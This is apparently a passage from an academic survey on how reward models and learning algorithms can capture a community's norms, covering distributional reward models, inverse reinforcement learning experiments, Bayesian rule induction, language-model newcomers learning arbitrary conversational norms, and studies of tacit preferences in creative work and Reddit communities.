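Richer reward models are designed to keep some of the information that a single score discards. The distributional models of Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a range of scores. One version learns a mean and a variance, and another learns probabilities for a fixed set of possible scores. In the guest example, the first version can match all three win rates almost exactly by giving A a mean of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10, B a score almost fixed at 0, and C a score almost fixed at −0.05. A's large standard deviation shows that A is divisive, which the ordinary reward model does not show.

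Siththaranjan and colleagues tried these models on a dataset in which some raters had judged which answer was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without telling the model which criterion each rater had used. They measured the share of variation in scores that the text of the responses explained. With the mean-and-variance version, this share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, which indicated that information was missing. They then ranked each response by a score near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful response higher 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 13.4 percent for the version with fixed possible scores when it used this cautious ranking. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower than the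 ordinary model's.

This kind of caution would steer the chatbot away from A, because some people strongly dislike it, and so give the Coast worse advice. The model also treats the scores of different responses as independent draws. It doesn't record that the people who reject A in one comparison are the same people who reject it in another, or identify them.

A mixture model can record differences between groups. It assumes a small number of hidden groups, each with its own scores, and estimates those scores, the size of each group and the probability that each rater belongs to it. With several firm answers from every rater, a mixture of two groups would recover the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A and the 60:40 split. With only one answer per rater, it could not recover them. Gölz and colleagues note the long-known result that mixtures of ranking models can be unidentifiable. Even when a mixture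 model finds the groups, it does not label them. In real data, the two largest groups might be people who like long answers and people who like short ones, and someone would still have to find out whether either was a community.

Personalised models fit scores to each user, from her own choices or from information about her. With enough comparisons they avoid the averaging problem, although Shirali and colleagues warn that training and storing a model for every person is costly. Norms pose a further difficulty, because more data about what the impatient Valley guest likes would make the advice suit her better but no more polite.

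### Reasons that a norm excludes

Even a reward model with perfect data from one community outputs its judgment as a number, which lends itself to trading considerations off against each other. Joseph Raz argued in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) that norms often work differently. Besides ordinary reasons for and against an action, he recognised exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will decide about their son's education only by considering the boy's interests. Colin's own convenience is still a reason, and it may be a strong one, but the promise gives him a reason not to act on it, rather than a stronger reason that outweighs it.

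Suppose the Valley has a norm that a host deciding whether to offer more food should consider whether the guest is unwell, but not what the meat cost. A reward model might learn to score offering more food 3 points above clearing the plates, minus 0.1 points for every coin the meat cost. It would then predict that raters favour the offer 95 percent of the time if the meat was free, 73 percent if it cost 20 coins and 27 percent if it cost 40. Raters who ignore the cost, as the norm requires, would favour the offer 95 percent of the time at any price. If the prompts mention only cheap meat, the two patterns are hard to tell apart.

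One reply is to add constraints, where the developer forbids certain responses and uses the score to choose among the rest. A large penalty would only make those responses rare. Under the RLHF objective with $\beta = 1$, if two responses start out equally likely and one scores ten points lower, it still appears about once for every 22,000 appearances of the other. But a constraint removes an option entirely, while Raz's norms remove only certain reasons for choosing it. The Valley can't forbid hosts to clear the plates, because clearing them is right when the guest is ill.

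Another reply is to order the considerations lexically. The host looks first at what the guest needs and considers the cost only to break a tie, so no amount of money can outweigh the guest's needs. A single score can represent this ordering over a finite list of responses, though generally not when both considerations vary continuously. But lexical ordering still lets the cost break ties, which an exclusionary norm would forbid.

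The most useful reply for reward modelling is the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's suggestion that excluding a reason is the extreme case of reducing its weight, where the weight falls to zero. A neural network can learn a score that ignores the price of meat in questions about guests but takes account of it in questions about shopping. Its rankings would then match those of people who exclude the cost. An examiner can test for this by varying the price over a wide range in the questions about guests and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

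Even when the rankings match, they leave out part of what the Valley's members would say. If a host clears the plates to save money and the guest turns out to have been ill, the aunt may agree that clearing them was right and still think the host mean. A score for the action alone can't express both judgments. Raters could supply the second judgment if the developer showed them two hosts who do the same thing for different reasons and asked which host deserved a reproach.

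## Controlled experiments on learning a group's norms by observation

Nobody has a complete list of a real community's norms to check a learner against, so experimenters invent the norms themselves or have people play a game simple enough for a computer to record every choice. Most learners in these experiments observe what others do, as an IRL algorithm does, and receive no comparisons from raters. The experiments are still relevant to preference learning because they show how much a learner must already know to recognise a norm in the behaviour it observes.

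### A cooking game with two groups of players

In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether an IRL algorithm could learn a cultural group's values by observing its members play a game. They later published the experiment as *Culturally-attuned AI* (2025), with an extra test and more cautious wording.

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked in which two players each cook onion soup in their own half of a kitchen and earn 10 points for every soup delivered. The left player has onions close to the stove, while the right player has to walk much further for them. The left player can put an onion on a "cooperation bridge" between the two halves, which saves the right player the walk but takes time away from the left player's own soups.

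The researchers recruited 300 adults living in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist on average, so the team expected them to share more. Everyone played three 60-second rounds against a bot they believed was another player. In the first and third rounds, the participant had the easy side, and the bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In the second round they swapped sides, and half the participants met a bot that shared its onions, while the other half met one that never did.

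In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance in samples of this size, but it is less than half the standard deviation within either group, so the groups overlapped heavily. Gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing, according to the 2023 preprint.

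For the IRL stage, the team cut the first-round recordings into 2,958 short traces. Each starts when a participant picks up an onion and ends when she drops it in her own pot or on the bridge. The team represented each moment of a trace with 18 numbers for where the player stood relative to the onions, the stove and the bridge, which way she faced, and whether there was an onion in the pot, on the bridge or in either player's hands. A small neural network converted these numbers into a reward. The algorithm trained an agent to maximise that reward, compared how often the agent and the people were in each state, adjusted the network to shrink the difference, and repeated the process.

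The researchers did this separately for the Latino traces, the White traces, the traces that ended on the bridge, and the traces that ended in the pot. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 for the Latino group and 0.08 for the White group. It was worth 1 for the agent that had seen only sharing and 0 for the agent that had seen no sharing.

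Oliveira and colleagues then tested the learned rewards in new situations. They rearranged the kitchen in six ways, some of which made sharing easier and some harder, and the reward learned from Latino players favoured sharing more in all six. They also wrote a problem about money, in which an agent starts with 5 units and its poorer neighbour with 2. Both face random expenses, and at each step the agent can keep its money or donate one unit. To carry the learned values over, the researchers matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" and "onions in pot" to "I have the resource" by hand. They also added a penalty for running out. The agent with values learned from Latino players donated more often than the one with values learned from White players.

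That result was almost inevitable, because the two agents differed only in how much they valued the other agent having money, and the one that valued it more gave more. The result also can't count as a new-case test, because no participant played the donation game. The published paper recommends testing whether Latino and White people really differ in that game. It also gives a reason for doubt: Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it as a local tradition of gift-giving.

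### A norm, a value or an average difference

The learned rewards reflect an average difference between the two samples, but it is less clear how much of that difference is cultural. Women made up 78 percent of the White participants and 52 percent of the Latino participants. The preprint reports that men shared more than women, and that this gender difference was about twice as large as the difference between the groups. Latino participants still shared significantly more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics. But the IRL agents learned from traces sorted only by group, so the rewards of 0.27 and 0.08 probably partly reflect gender.

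One could call the reward for the other player's onion a value, in the limited sense that it measures how much an average participant would give up for a stranger in this game. Even that depends on how participants understood the game, since someone might have shared because she took the bot's call for help as an instruction. The researchers also paid everyone the same amount however many soups they delivered, so sharing lowered participants' scores but not their pay. Oliveira and colleagues suspect that this widened the gap.

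There is very little evidence that the players had a norm of sharing. Such a norm would mean that they thought it wrong to ignore the call for help, or expected others to think so. The researchers didn't ask about these beliefs, and the bot had no way to reproach anyone. Players might have shared because they liked to, because they were afraid not to, or because of a norm, just as a guest might take off his shoes for any of these reasons, and the record would look the same. Only 16 percent of the traces ended on the bridge, so even if there was a norm of sharing, players still put most onions in their own pots.

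In data that the algorithm never used, participants who received help in the second round shared about twice as many onions per soup in the third round as in the first, while those who met the selfish bot hardly changed. One minute with a generous stranger was enough to change how people behaved, and by the third round the initial difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant. On Bicchieri's account, people behave this way when they follow a rule on condition that others do. But gratitude would have the same effect, and so would noticing what the bridge was for. Asking participants what most players did, and what most players expected, would have helped separate these explanations. An IRL agent trained only on the first round treats each group's generosity as fixed, so it cannot represent any of the three.

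The preprint describes its agents as acquiring a community's "moral, ethical, and cultural codes". The published version claims only that agents can learn "culturally-typical behaviors and values", which is closer to what the experiment supports.

### A learner that assumes norms exist

An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that can infer only rewards will attribute all behavior to individual preferences. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner that can also attribute behavior to norms. It assumes that the agents around it all follow one set of rules while pursuing their own interests, and tries to infer those rules.

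The experiment is a simulation without human participants. Agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a territory and a visible role, such as farmer or cleaner. The learner starts with a list of 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on stepping onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations, which have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds more than 30 percent of the river polluted must clean it within 20 steps.

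The learner updates its belief in each rule separately using Bayes' theorem. For a rule $n$ and an observed action $a$,

$$\frac{P(n \mid a)}{P(\text{not } n \mid a)} = \frac{P(a \mid n)}{P(a \mid \text{not } n)} \times \frac{P(n)}{P(\text{not } n)}$$

The last fraction is the odds the learner gave the rule beforehand. The middle fraction is the probability of the action with the rule divided by its probability without the rule. To estimate it, the learner works out what the other agent would do in each case, which requires a model of what that agent gains and loses. An action that fits a rule and goes against the agent's interests is strong evidence for the rule.

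Suppose such a learner arrives in the Valley and assigns a 5 percent probability to the rule "refuse the first offer". It estimates that a hungry guest would refuse 88 percent of the time under the rule and 12 percent of the time without it. Each refusal multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 7.3, so the learner's confidence rises to 28 percent after one refusal, 74 percent after two and just over 95 percent after three.

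In the simulation, the learner watched three experienced agents who followed five of the 68 rules. It became confident of most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn from sanctions by trial and error had needed millions. It did badly on the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner in apples, because farmers often failed to catch up with the cleaner in time and the learner tended to conclude that the duty did not exist. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that many human obligations are hard to meet but still in force.

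The learner also inferred many rules that nobody was following. The table shows the results with five rules in force. A rule counts as learned once the learner assigns it a probability of at least 95 percent.

| Share of the run completed | Real rules that it learned | Learned rules that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 57% | 43% |
| 75% | 79% | 34% |
| 100% | 83% | 32% |

By the end, the learner had found most of the real rules, but about two thirds of the rules it had learned were false. This share grew as it watched for longer. When only one rule was in force, 6 percent of the rules it had learned by the end were real.

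Some of these errors came from overlapping candidate rules, since anyone who obeys a rule about a river that is 30 percent dirty will also seem to obey one about a river that is 40 percent dirty. The learner evaluated each rule separately, so it couldn't use one to explain away the other. Other errors were closer to mistaking a habit for a norm. Because the cleaners did their work, nobody moved around while the river was more than 55 percent dirty, and the learner inferred that moving then was forbidden.

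The same thing would happen with tea in the Valley. If the learner assumes that guests like tea and coffee equally, it expects tea half the time without a rule and, say, 88 percent of the time with one. Eleven cups of tea in a row would lead it to infer that guests must drink tea. It can explain behaviour only by self-interest or by a norm, and a habit is neither, so it would mistake the habit for a norm. It would therefore fail the separation test for the opposite reason to an ordinary IRL algorithm.

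The agents in the simulation don't punish or approve of anything. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out to study how agents learn the content of rules, and they note that sanctions would provide evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it. With sanctions, a learner could check whether anyone had objected when somebody ordered coffee.

Two further experiments put learners in changing groups. In one, old agents died and new ones replaced them. Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when they lived for 600. One reason is that only two of the six agents held each role, so a newcomer could learn its role's duties from just one other agent. In the other experiment, three learners started without any norms and tried out rules at random. Each took the others' trials as evidence of norms, and they converged on a shared set of rules,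 many of them useless. The researchers regard this as a possible account of how norms arise. It is also a warning for anyone who wants to recover existing norms, because the learners became sure of rules that none of them had held at the start.

### A newcomer that has to earn its replies

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a community that punishes breaches of its norms. The design follows team member Gillian Hadfield's view that learning a group's norms means learning what the group enforces.

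Two background agents and a newcomer, all language models, discuss 50 hard multiple-choice questions. The background agents know a norm and follow it. If the newcomer's message also follows the norm, they share their reasoning, which usually helps the newcomer answer correctly. Otherwise they reply "No response" and never explain what was wrong. The newcomer only watches at first, then takes part more and more often.

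The researchers wrote 48 norms of the kind Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call silly. One requires a star emoji, another the word "true" exactly twice, and a third the made-up word "drendal" in place of "and". No training text would have taught a model that a community insists on "drendal", so a newcomer that uses it must have learned it from the conversation.

In the simplest condition, the newcomer's prompt contained a record of its last ten discussions, including the replies it received. The newcomer almost never learned the norm this way, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30 percent. Using a version of Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not fix this. The team then tried four designs of a normative module, a separate language model that edited the newcomer's message before it was sent.

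| Module | How it works | What its prompt tells it about norms |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Rewrites the message to resemble the transcripts | Nothing, except to match their "communication patterns" |
| Infer and edit | Writes a description of the rule, then applies it | Some agents follow certain criteria and are unhelpful to those who don't |
| Contrastive | Compares compliant messages with ones that met a refusal | A hidden norm exists, and breaking it leads to exclusion |
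| Theory of mind | Estimates what each background agent believes the rule to be | A hidden norm exists, and it concerns small matters of wording and format |

All four followed the norms more often than the newcomer with memory alone. Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs an explicit component for reasoning about norms. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because three of the modules also received a large hint. The prompt for the newcomer with memory alone included instructions to re-establish dialogue if others were unwilling to engage, but it didn't mention a norm. Adding the same one-sentence hint to that prompt would have shown how much of the improvement came from the modules' structure and how much came from knowing what to look for.

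Direct edit, which never states a rule, did best and followed the norms 61 percent of the time. Infer and edit depended heavily on the model that ran it, following the norms 63 percent of the time with Gemma 4 31B but only 6 percent with Qwen3 8B. More elaborate reasoning about other minds added little. In a smaller test on six norms, the theory-of-mind module followed the norms 20.0 percent of the time, and asking it what the background agents thought of the newcomer raised this to 21.1 percent.

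Norms that required one local change, such as adding a symbol, were the easiest, averaging 61 percent. Norms that required using a word an exact number of times averaged 17 percent. Many of these failures are weak evidence about norm learning, since a model may learn that it should write "true" exactly twice and still miscount.

Some of the prompts also hindered the modules, because hints about what norms look like make some norms easier to find but prevent the modules from finding others. The theory-of-mind prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences in length, although several of the 48 norms concern length, such as keeping a message under 30 words. The contrastive module's editing prompt specifies plain text with no special characters, although many norms require a symbol or an emoji.

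### Copying quirks along with the norm

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual background agents quirks drawn from the same list as the norms. For example, the community might insist on a lightning bolt while one agent also liked to include stars. Leaving out the stars never led to a refusal. This is a direct version of the separation test, with quirks standing in for habits and personal preferences.

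The modules failed this test. Those that followed the norm most often also copied the quirks most often, and many copied the quirks more often than they followed the norm. The modules designed to attend to refusals copied the quirks somewhat less. In one run, the theory-of-mind module correctly identified the lightning bolt but wrote that every message must also contain a star and the words "side" and "velmish". It also gave the symbols made-up purposes, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points. In another run, the norm was a star, but the contrastive module gave "velmish" as the norm.

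A newcomer to the Valley who made this mistake would copy the aunt by refusing the first helping, drinking tea and humming while clearing the plates. Her hosts would find her polite and slightly odd. She would get a perfect score on a matching test that covered only her responses to offers of food.

Children often copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. In the studies that Wynn and colleagues summarise, children often do this because they take an adult's strange action to be the proper way to do things. That is a sensible guess for someone who doesn't yet know the rules, and a language model could make it for the same reason. Adding an unnecessary star has no penalty, whereas leaving out something required brings a refusal. But in a 2016 study, preschoolers tended to drop the useless steps when they would lose something by copying them.

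To see whether language models do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the background agents long-winded quirks, such as opening with a sonnet or listing twelve reasoning steps. The newcomer and its module were both told about the limit. A selective learner would have dropped the quirks and kept the norm, but compliance with the norm and accuracy on the questions both fell steeply, by more than half for Gemma 4 31B, previously the strongest model. The researchers infer that the models kept copying the quirks and ran out of words. This is plausible, particularly because the models that copied the most also declined the most, but long quirks could also have hidden the norm by filling the transcripts with other material. Some quirks, such as numbered reasoning steps, also look like a good way to answer a hard question.

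The evidence needed to tell the norm from a quirk was available, since both background agents followed the norm, while a quirk belonged to one agent. The newcomer could also have left out the star once to see whether the others still replied. None of the modules plans such a trial, and the researchers recommend building learners that check whether a message would have been refused without a given feature. Because the evidence was available, this problem differs from the non-identifiability of rewards.

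The setting was easier than most real communities in some ways, because every breach of the norm brought the same reaction at once and the background agents never punished anyone by mistake. It was also harder, because the rules were arbitrary and a language model could not use what it had read about manners. The Valley's word "greedy" would point a model towards the norm about second helpings, but nothing it has read would point it towards "drendal". The newcomer was also a small model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The norms concerned only the surface of a text and applied in every situation, whereas the Valley makes an exception for ill guests.

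The models learned only at run time, through their prompts. The researchers did not train any model on preferences, so their results don't show whether a reward model trained on a community's own comparisons would similarly confuse the community's norms with its members' quirks.

### Learning how agents weigh their values

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) have a learner first work out what each value means in practice, and then how much each agent cares about it. They apply the method to two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers on a road network modelled on Shanghai's.

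Experts teach the learner the meaning of each value by comparing options with respect to that value alone, for example by judging which of two routes is more sustainable. The learner fits a reward to each value from these comparisons. It then watches an agent's choices and looks for weights that would explain them:

$$R_j(s,a) = \sum_i w_{j,i}\, R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

Here $R_{v_i}(s,a)$ is how well action $a$ in situation $s$ serves value $v_i$, and $w_{j,i}$ is the weight agent $j$ gives that value. In the paper's example, a route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who weighs efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability, the city route totals $2(-1.8) - 2.0 = -5.6$ and the motorway −5.4, so she takes the motorway even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to her.

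Asking experts about one named value at a time is less vague than asking "which response is better?" But the method assumes all the agents understand each value in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues admit that this may not be true, since some people take fairness to mean balanced give and take, while others take it to mean an equal share of the work.

The Valley and the Coast disagree in this way. Suppose the relevant values are pleasing the host and eating soon, and experts from the Coast supply the meanings. They will say that accepting at once pleases the host more, and it also brings the food sooner. A Valley guest who refuses once has chosen the worse option on both counts, so no positive weights can explain her choice. If experts from the Valley supply the meanings instead, refusing once pleases the host more, and a modest weight on pleasing the host explains her choice.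 The method can therefore handle both communities, but only if someone already knows that it needs a separate meaning of hospitality for each.

The method does not represent norms explicitly, so they can enter only through its model of the world, for example as a chance that somebody will detect and punish a breach. Every norm is then explained by fear of the consequences, as if the guest takes off his shoes because he is afraid of what will happen if he keeps them on.

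### What the learners knew before they started

| Study | What the researchers supplied | What the learner had to infer | Evidence of disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | Group labels and 18 hand-picked numbers for each moment of play | How much each feature is worth to an average member | None |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | 68 candidate rules, a model of the other agents' interests, and the assumption that everyone follows the same rules | Which of the rules are in force | None |
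| Wynn and colleagues | Transcripts and, for three of the four modules, the information that a norm exists | What the norm is, with no list to choose from | Refusals to reply |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Names for the values, experts' comparisons on each value, and the assumption that its meaning is shared | A reward for each value and each agent's weights | Only as a risk of punishment in the model of the world |

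Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner was fast largely because the five real rules were on its list. It can never learn a rule that is missing from the list, however many dinners it watches. To prepare a list for the Valley, somebody would have to think of every exception in advance, including those for siblings and for guests who have been ill. Wynn and colleagues' modules had no list and could in principle have discovered any rule, but they often learned the wrong one. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest combining a language model, which proposes likely rules, with a Bayesian learner, which tests them against what people do. A language model could probably suggest the exception for illness, because its training data describes many societies that excuse the sick.

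Comparisons could also help with the quirks, if the developer chose the pairs carefully. A developer might ask members of Wynn and colleagues' debating community which of two messages deserves a reply. If every message contains both a lightning bolt and a star, or neither, a reward model can assign reward to the bolt, the star or both and predict the members' choices equally well. Comparing a message that has only a bolt with one that has only a star would distinguish these possibilities. In ordinary RLHF, however, the candidates come from the model being trained, and a model that has already learned to copy the bolt and the star together will seldom produce such a pair.

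## Judgments that communities make in the ordinary course of life

People routinely judge one another's work and conduct without a developer asking them to. Editors turn down stories, moderators delete posts, and readers vote comments up or down. Most of these people belong to the community whose standards they apply, and they judge for their own purposes. Enough of these verdicts are public to train a model on, so researchers can check whether it picks up standards that nobody has written down.

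### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't fully put into words, writing in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished somatic tacit knowledge, which is in the body, from collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a social group and is acquired by taking part in the group's life. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge. Riding it through the traffic of a particular city also takes collective knowledge, as does knowing when to accept a second helping in the Valley. Collins and Martin Kusch argued that some collective activities, such as writing a genuine love letter, can never be reduced to fixed rules because the group keeps changing what counts as doing them well.

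Written rules don't remove the need for this knowledge. In one case, food-safety inspectors applying the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time. Reviewing one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not.

### Programs, rubrics and trained models

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a community's judgment cannot be put into words. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, covers 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Its 42 tasks use existing judgments instead of asking people for new ones. Each task is to predict an outcome, such as whether a conference accepted a paper, which stories made a best-of list, or how many upvotes a joke received.

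Of the 317 million judgments, about 295 million are upvotes on jokes and engagement with news outlets' tweets, and only 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews or votes. For training, the researchers reduced the judgments on each text to a label, such as accepted or rejected.

They compared three ways of predicting the label:

- Programs run fixed checks on the text, such as whether a change to some code makes a test fail.
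- Stated criteria add rubrics, each described in words and scored by a language model. One rubric for mathematics asks whether every step of an argument is justified.
- The full model is a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained directly on the texts and their labels. It resembles a reward model, and one version also receives the scores on the stated criteria.

The measure of success is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser. Guessing gives 0.5. The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus that of the stated criteria, and the articulated share is the part of the full model's advantage over guessing that the stated criteria reproduce:

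$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{stated}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on short stories, the stated criteria score 0.665 and the full model scores 0.792, a gap of 0.127. The articulated share, which is the stated criteria's gain over a 0.5 baseline divided by the full model's gain, is 0.165 / 0.292, or 57 percent.

The next table gives the shares by field, worked out from the full results for the 28 tasks that have a usable full model.

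| Field | Tasks | Median articulated share | Range across tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Fiction | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Academia | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

The paper groups humour with fiction and academia as fields where people can state only 61 to 85 percent of the shared preference, but it also calls humour highly articulable. Both descriptions rest on the same median of 85 percent, which puts humour much closer to law than to fiction. Humour stands out because programs capture only about 30 percent of its shared preference, so people can explain why a joke works but can't easily write a program to check it. The median is also somewhat uncertain. For moderators' removals on a joke forum, the stated criteria have an AUC of 0.904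 in the main results and 0.701 in a robustness check. With the lower figure, humour's median would be 81 percent.

### Could better criteria close the gap?

A gap might only mean that the researchers hadn't thought of the right criteria. They used four automated methods to search for them, most of which involve showing a language model examples of winners and losers and asking what distinguishes them. They then estimated the value of what the search had missed, using a technique that ecologists apply to unseen species. If nearly every animal in today's traps belongs to a species already on the list, few species remain to be found. Similarly, let $\mu$ be the share of proposals in the last round of searching that had never come up before, and let $G$ be the improvement in AUC from that round. The estimated limit on what further searching could add is

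$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

If the last round added 0.01 and 40 percent of its proposals were new, the limit would be about 0.007. The formula assumes that searches find the most valuable criteria first, so one important criterion that everyone overlooked would invalidate it. Spangher and colleagues tested the limit by stopping earlier searches partway and checking what the next rounds added. The limit held at all 30 stopping points.

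The paper's conclusion that more criteria would not close the gaps is convincing for short stories. Going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levels off at about 0.668. The conclusion is too strong for some other tasks, where the limit is larger than the gap.

| What the task predicts | Gap | Limit on undiscovered criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Press releases that news outlets pick up | 0.025 | 0.130 |
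| Comic tweets that a television show's staff choose | 0.029 | 0.101 |
| Papers that a conference singles out for a spotlight or talk | 0.050 | 0.086 |
| The BBC's most-read articles | 0.045 | 0.065 |
| Upvotes on jokes | 0.039 | 0.022 |
| Public comments that a government agency answers | 0.041 | 0.013 |

Only ten tasks have such a limit. No human expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert might state things that the automated search missed.

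The gap could also be too large because the full model might rely on irrelevant patterns, such as the first answer on a page or posts of a certain length tending to win. For 13 tasks, the researchers listed features like these and subtracted their influence from the full model's scores. With 70 features removed, its AUC for short stories fell from 0.792 to 0.737. This was still well above the AUC for the stated criteria, though the articulated share rose to about 70 percent. For citations of academic papers, the full model's AUC fell from 0.884 to 0.773, compared with 0.724 for the stated criteria. But in ten of the 13 tasks, the corrected model did no better than the stated criteria.

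Spangher and colleagues call the correction deliberately harsh, because a longer story may also be a better one, and subtracting the effect of length then removes real quality. They therefore treat the ten results as uninformative. That is fair, but it leaves the evidence for a gap strong for stories and citations and much weaker elsewhere.

### Larger gaps where more people judge

Expert selections are the easiest judgments to reproduce from stated criteria, and popular votes are the hardest. In academia, the articulated share is 64 percent for papers that win prizes or spotlights, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. In fiction, there is no gap for a best-of list chosen by editors, while the gap for readers' upvotes is one of the largest. Across the 28 tasks, the gap tends to grow with the number of people involved in each judgment (rank correlation 0.46).

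This fits Collins's idea that groups hold knowledge which no member can spell out. But a prize committee usually has to defend its choices, which may push it towards reasons it can state, while voters don't have to explain theirs. According to the paper's appendix, the correlation also largely reflects the difference between votes and other verdicts. And for votes, the number of people is partly built into the label, since a story with many upvotes is by definition a winner.

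A crowd may also contain several communities. Reddit is a website made up of separate forums, called subreddits, where users vote on one another's posts and comments. One test used posts that moderators had removed or kept in four subreddits. When the researchers fitted the stated criteria to all four together, the AUC was only 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When they fitted the same criteria to each subreddit separately, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of what the stated criteria had seemed unable to capture was disagreement between subreddits about which criteria mattered. The same thing happened with the Valley and the Coast, where a pooled score hid two standards that were each fairly easy to describe. In eight other tasks, however, dividing the data by genre, agency or subject area left the gap between the stated criteria and the full model as large as before.

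Familiarity with what a community has already produced explains part of the gap for citations. The researchers gave the citation model no new criteria, only information about how often people had cited the most similar papers, and this closed 46 percent of the gap. The same kind of information did not narrow the gap for jokes. Two annotators who read the texts with the largest gaps often mentioned novelty, clear writing and a twist, but found these qualities hard to describe further.

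### What stated criteria lose

In 16 tasks, people had chosen one text from a group, such as one answer to a question. In 13 of these, the full model picked their choice more often than the stated-criteria model did. The difference was largest for citations. When the two models picked different papers and one of them was right, the full model was right about four times out of five.

The researchers also had each model rank a set of texts written by language models, along with some written by humans. On average, the full model's top choice was at about the 70th percentile of the ranking by stated criteria, while the top choice by stated criteria was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's ranking. Choosing by the stated criteria therefore lost more in the full model's ranking than choosing by the full model lost in the ranking by stated criteria. For a prompt about a necromancer,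 the stated criteria favoured a scene full of dialogue that got top marks for escalation and payoff and none for voice. The full model ranked a quiet first-person account higher, though it got top marks for voice and none for escalation or payoff.

No people judged the generated texts, so the full model may have been wrong about them. The researchers compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people aim at it. But they didn't train a chatbot on either score, so how far a trained system would drift is untested.

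The study supports the limited claim that training on a community's verdicts can capture shared standards that a list of criteria misses. That counts in favour of learning from people's choices, at a time when developers increasingly rely on written specifications and AI feedback.

This doesn't show that the full model has recovered a practice-embedded norm. All the tasks concern creative or professional work, and admiring a short story is different from holding its author to a rule. Spangher and colleagues say they have only ruled out other explanations for the gap, not shown that it is tacit knowledge. For most tasks, they also can't separate shared preferences from differences between individuals. Predicting verdicts on more texts of the same kind is only the matching test.

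### Norms of online communities

Studies of Reddit come closer to manners, because they look at how people talk to one another. *ValueScope* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined comments from 2019 to 2023 in 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science and finance. It started from Jackson's return potential model (1966), a curve that shows how much a group approves of each amount of some behaviour and peaks at the ideal amount. The Valley's curve for the number of times a guest refuses food would peak at one, and the Coast's at zero.

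Such a curve is hard to draw from real comments because polite and rude comments usually differ in many other ways. Park and colleagues therefore had a language model write five versions of each comment, ranging for example from very toxic to very supportive, while keeping its content. A second model measured the change in tone. A third, trained separately on each subreddit's votes, predicted how many more upvotes than downvotes each version would get. In their example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5, so they attribute the three extra points to formality.

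The curves differed even between closely related communities. Members of r/askscience, where people ask scientists questions, strongly favoured serious and supportive replies. Members of r/shittyaskscience, a parody of it, favoured supportive replies less strongly. In the political subreddits, approval dropped steeply as comments became more casual.

People also changed how they wrote from one community to another. The same users wrote more politely and formally in r/stocks than in r/wallstreetbets, a forum known for profanity and risky bets, but changed much less between r/republican and r/democrats. These shifts are good evidence that the communities have different standards, since a difference in who joins them can't explain why one person writes differently in each.

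The curves are based on a model's predictions, because no subreddit voted on the rewritten comments. On real comments, the vote model picked the more popular of two about 74 percent of the time. Annotators who knew the communities gave 71 percent of the rewrites a passing mark for overall quality, compared with 91 percent of the originals. The measured dislike of a tone may therefore partly reflect awkward writing in the rewrites.

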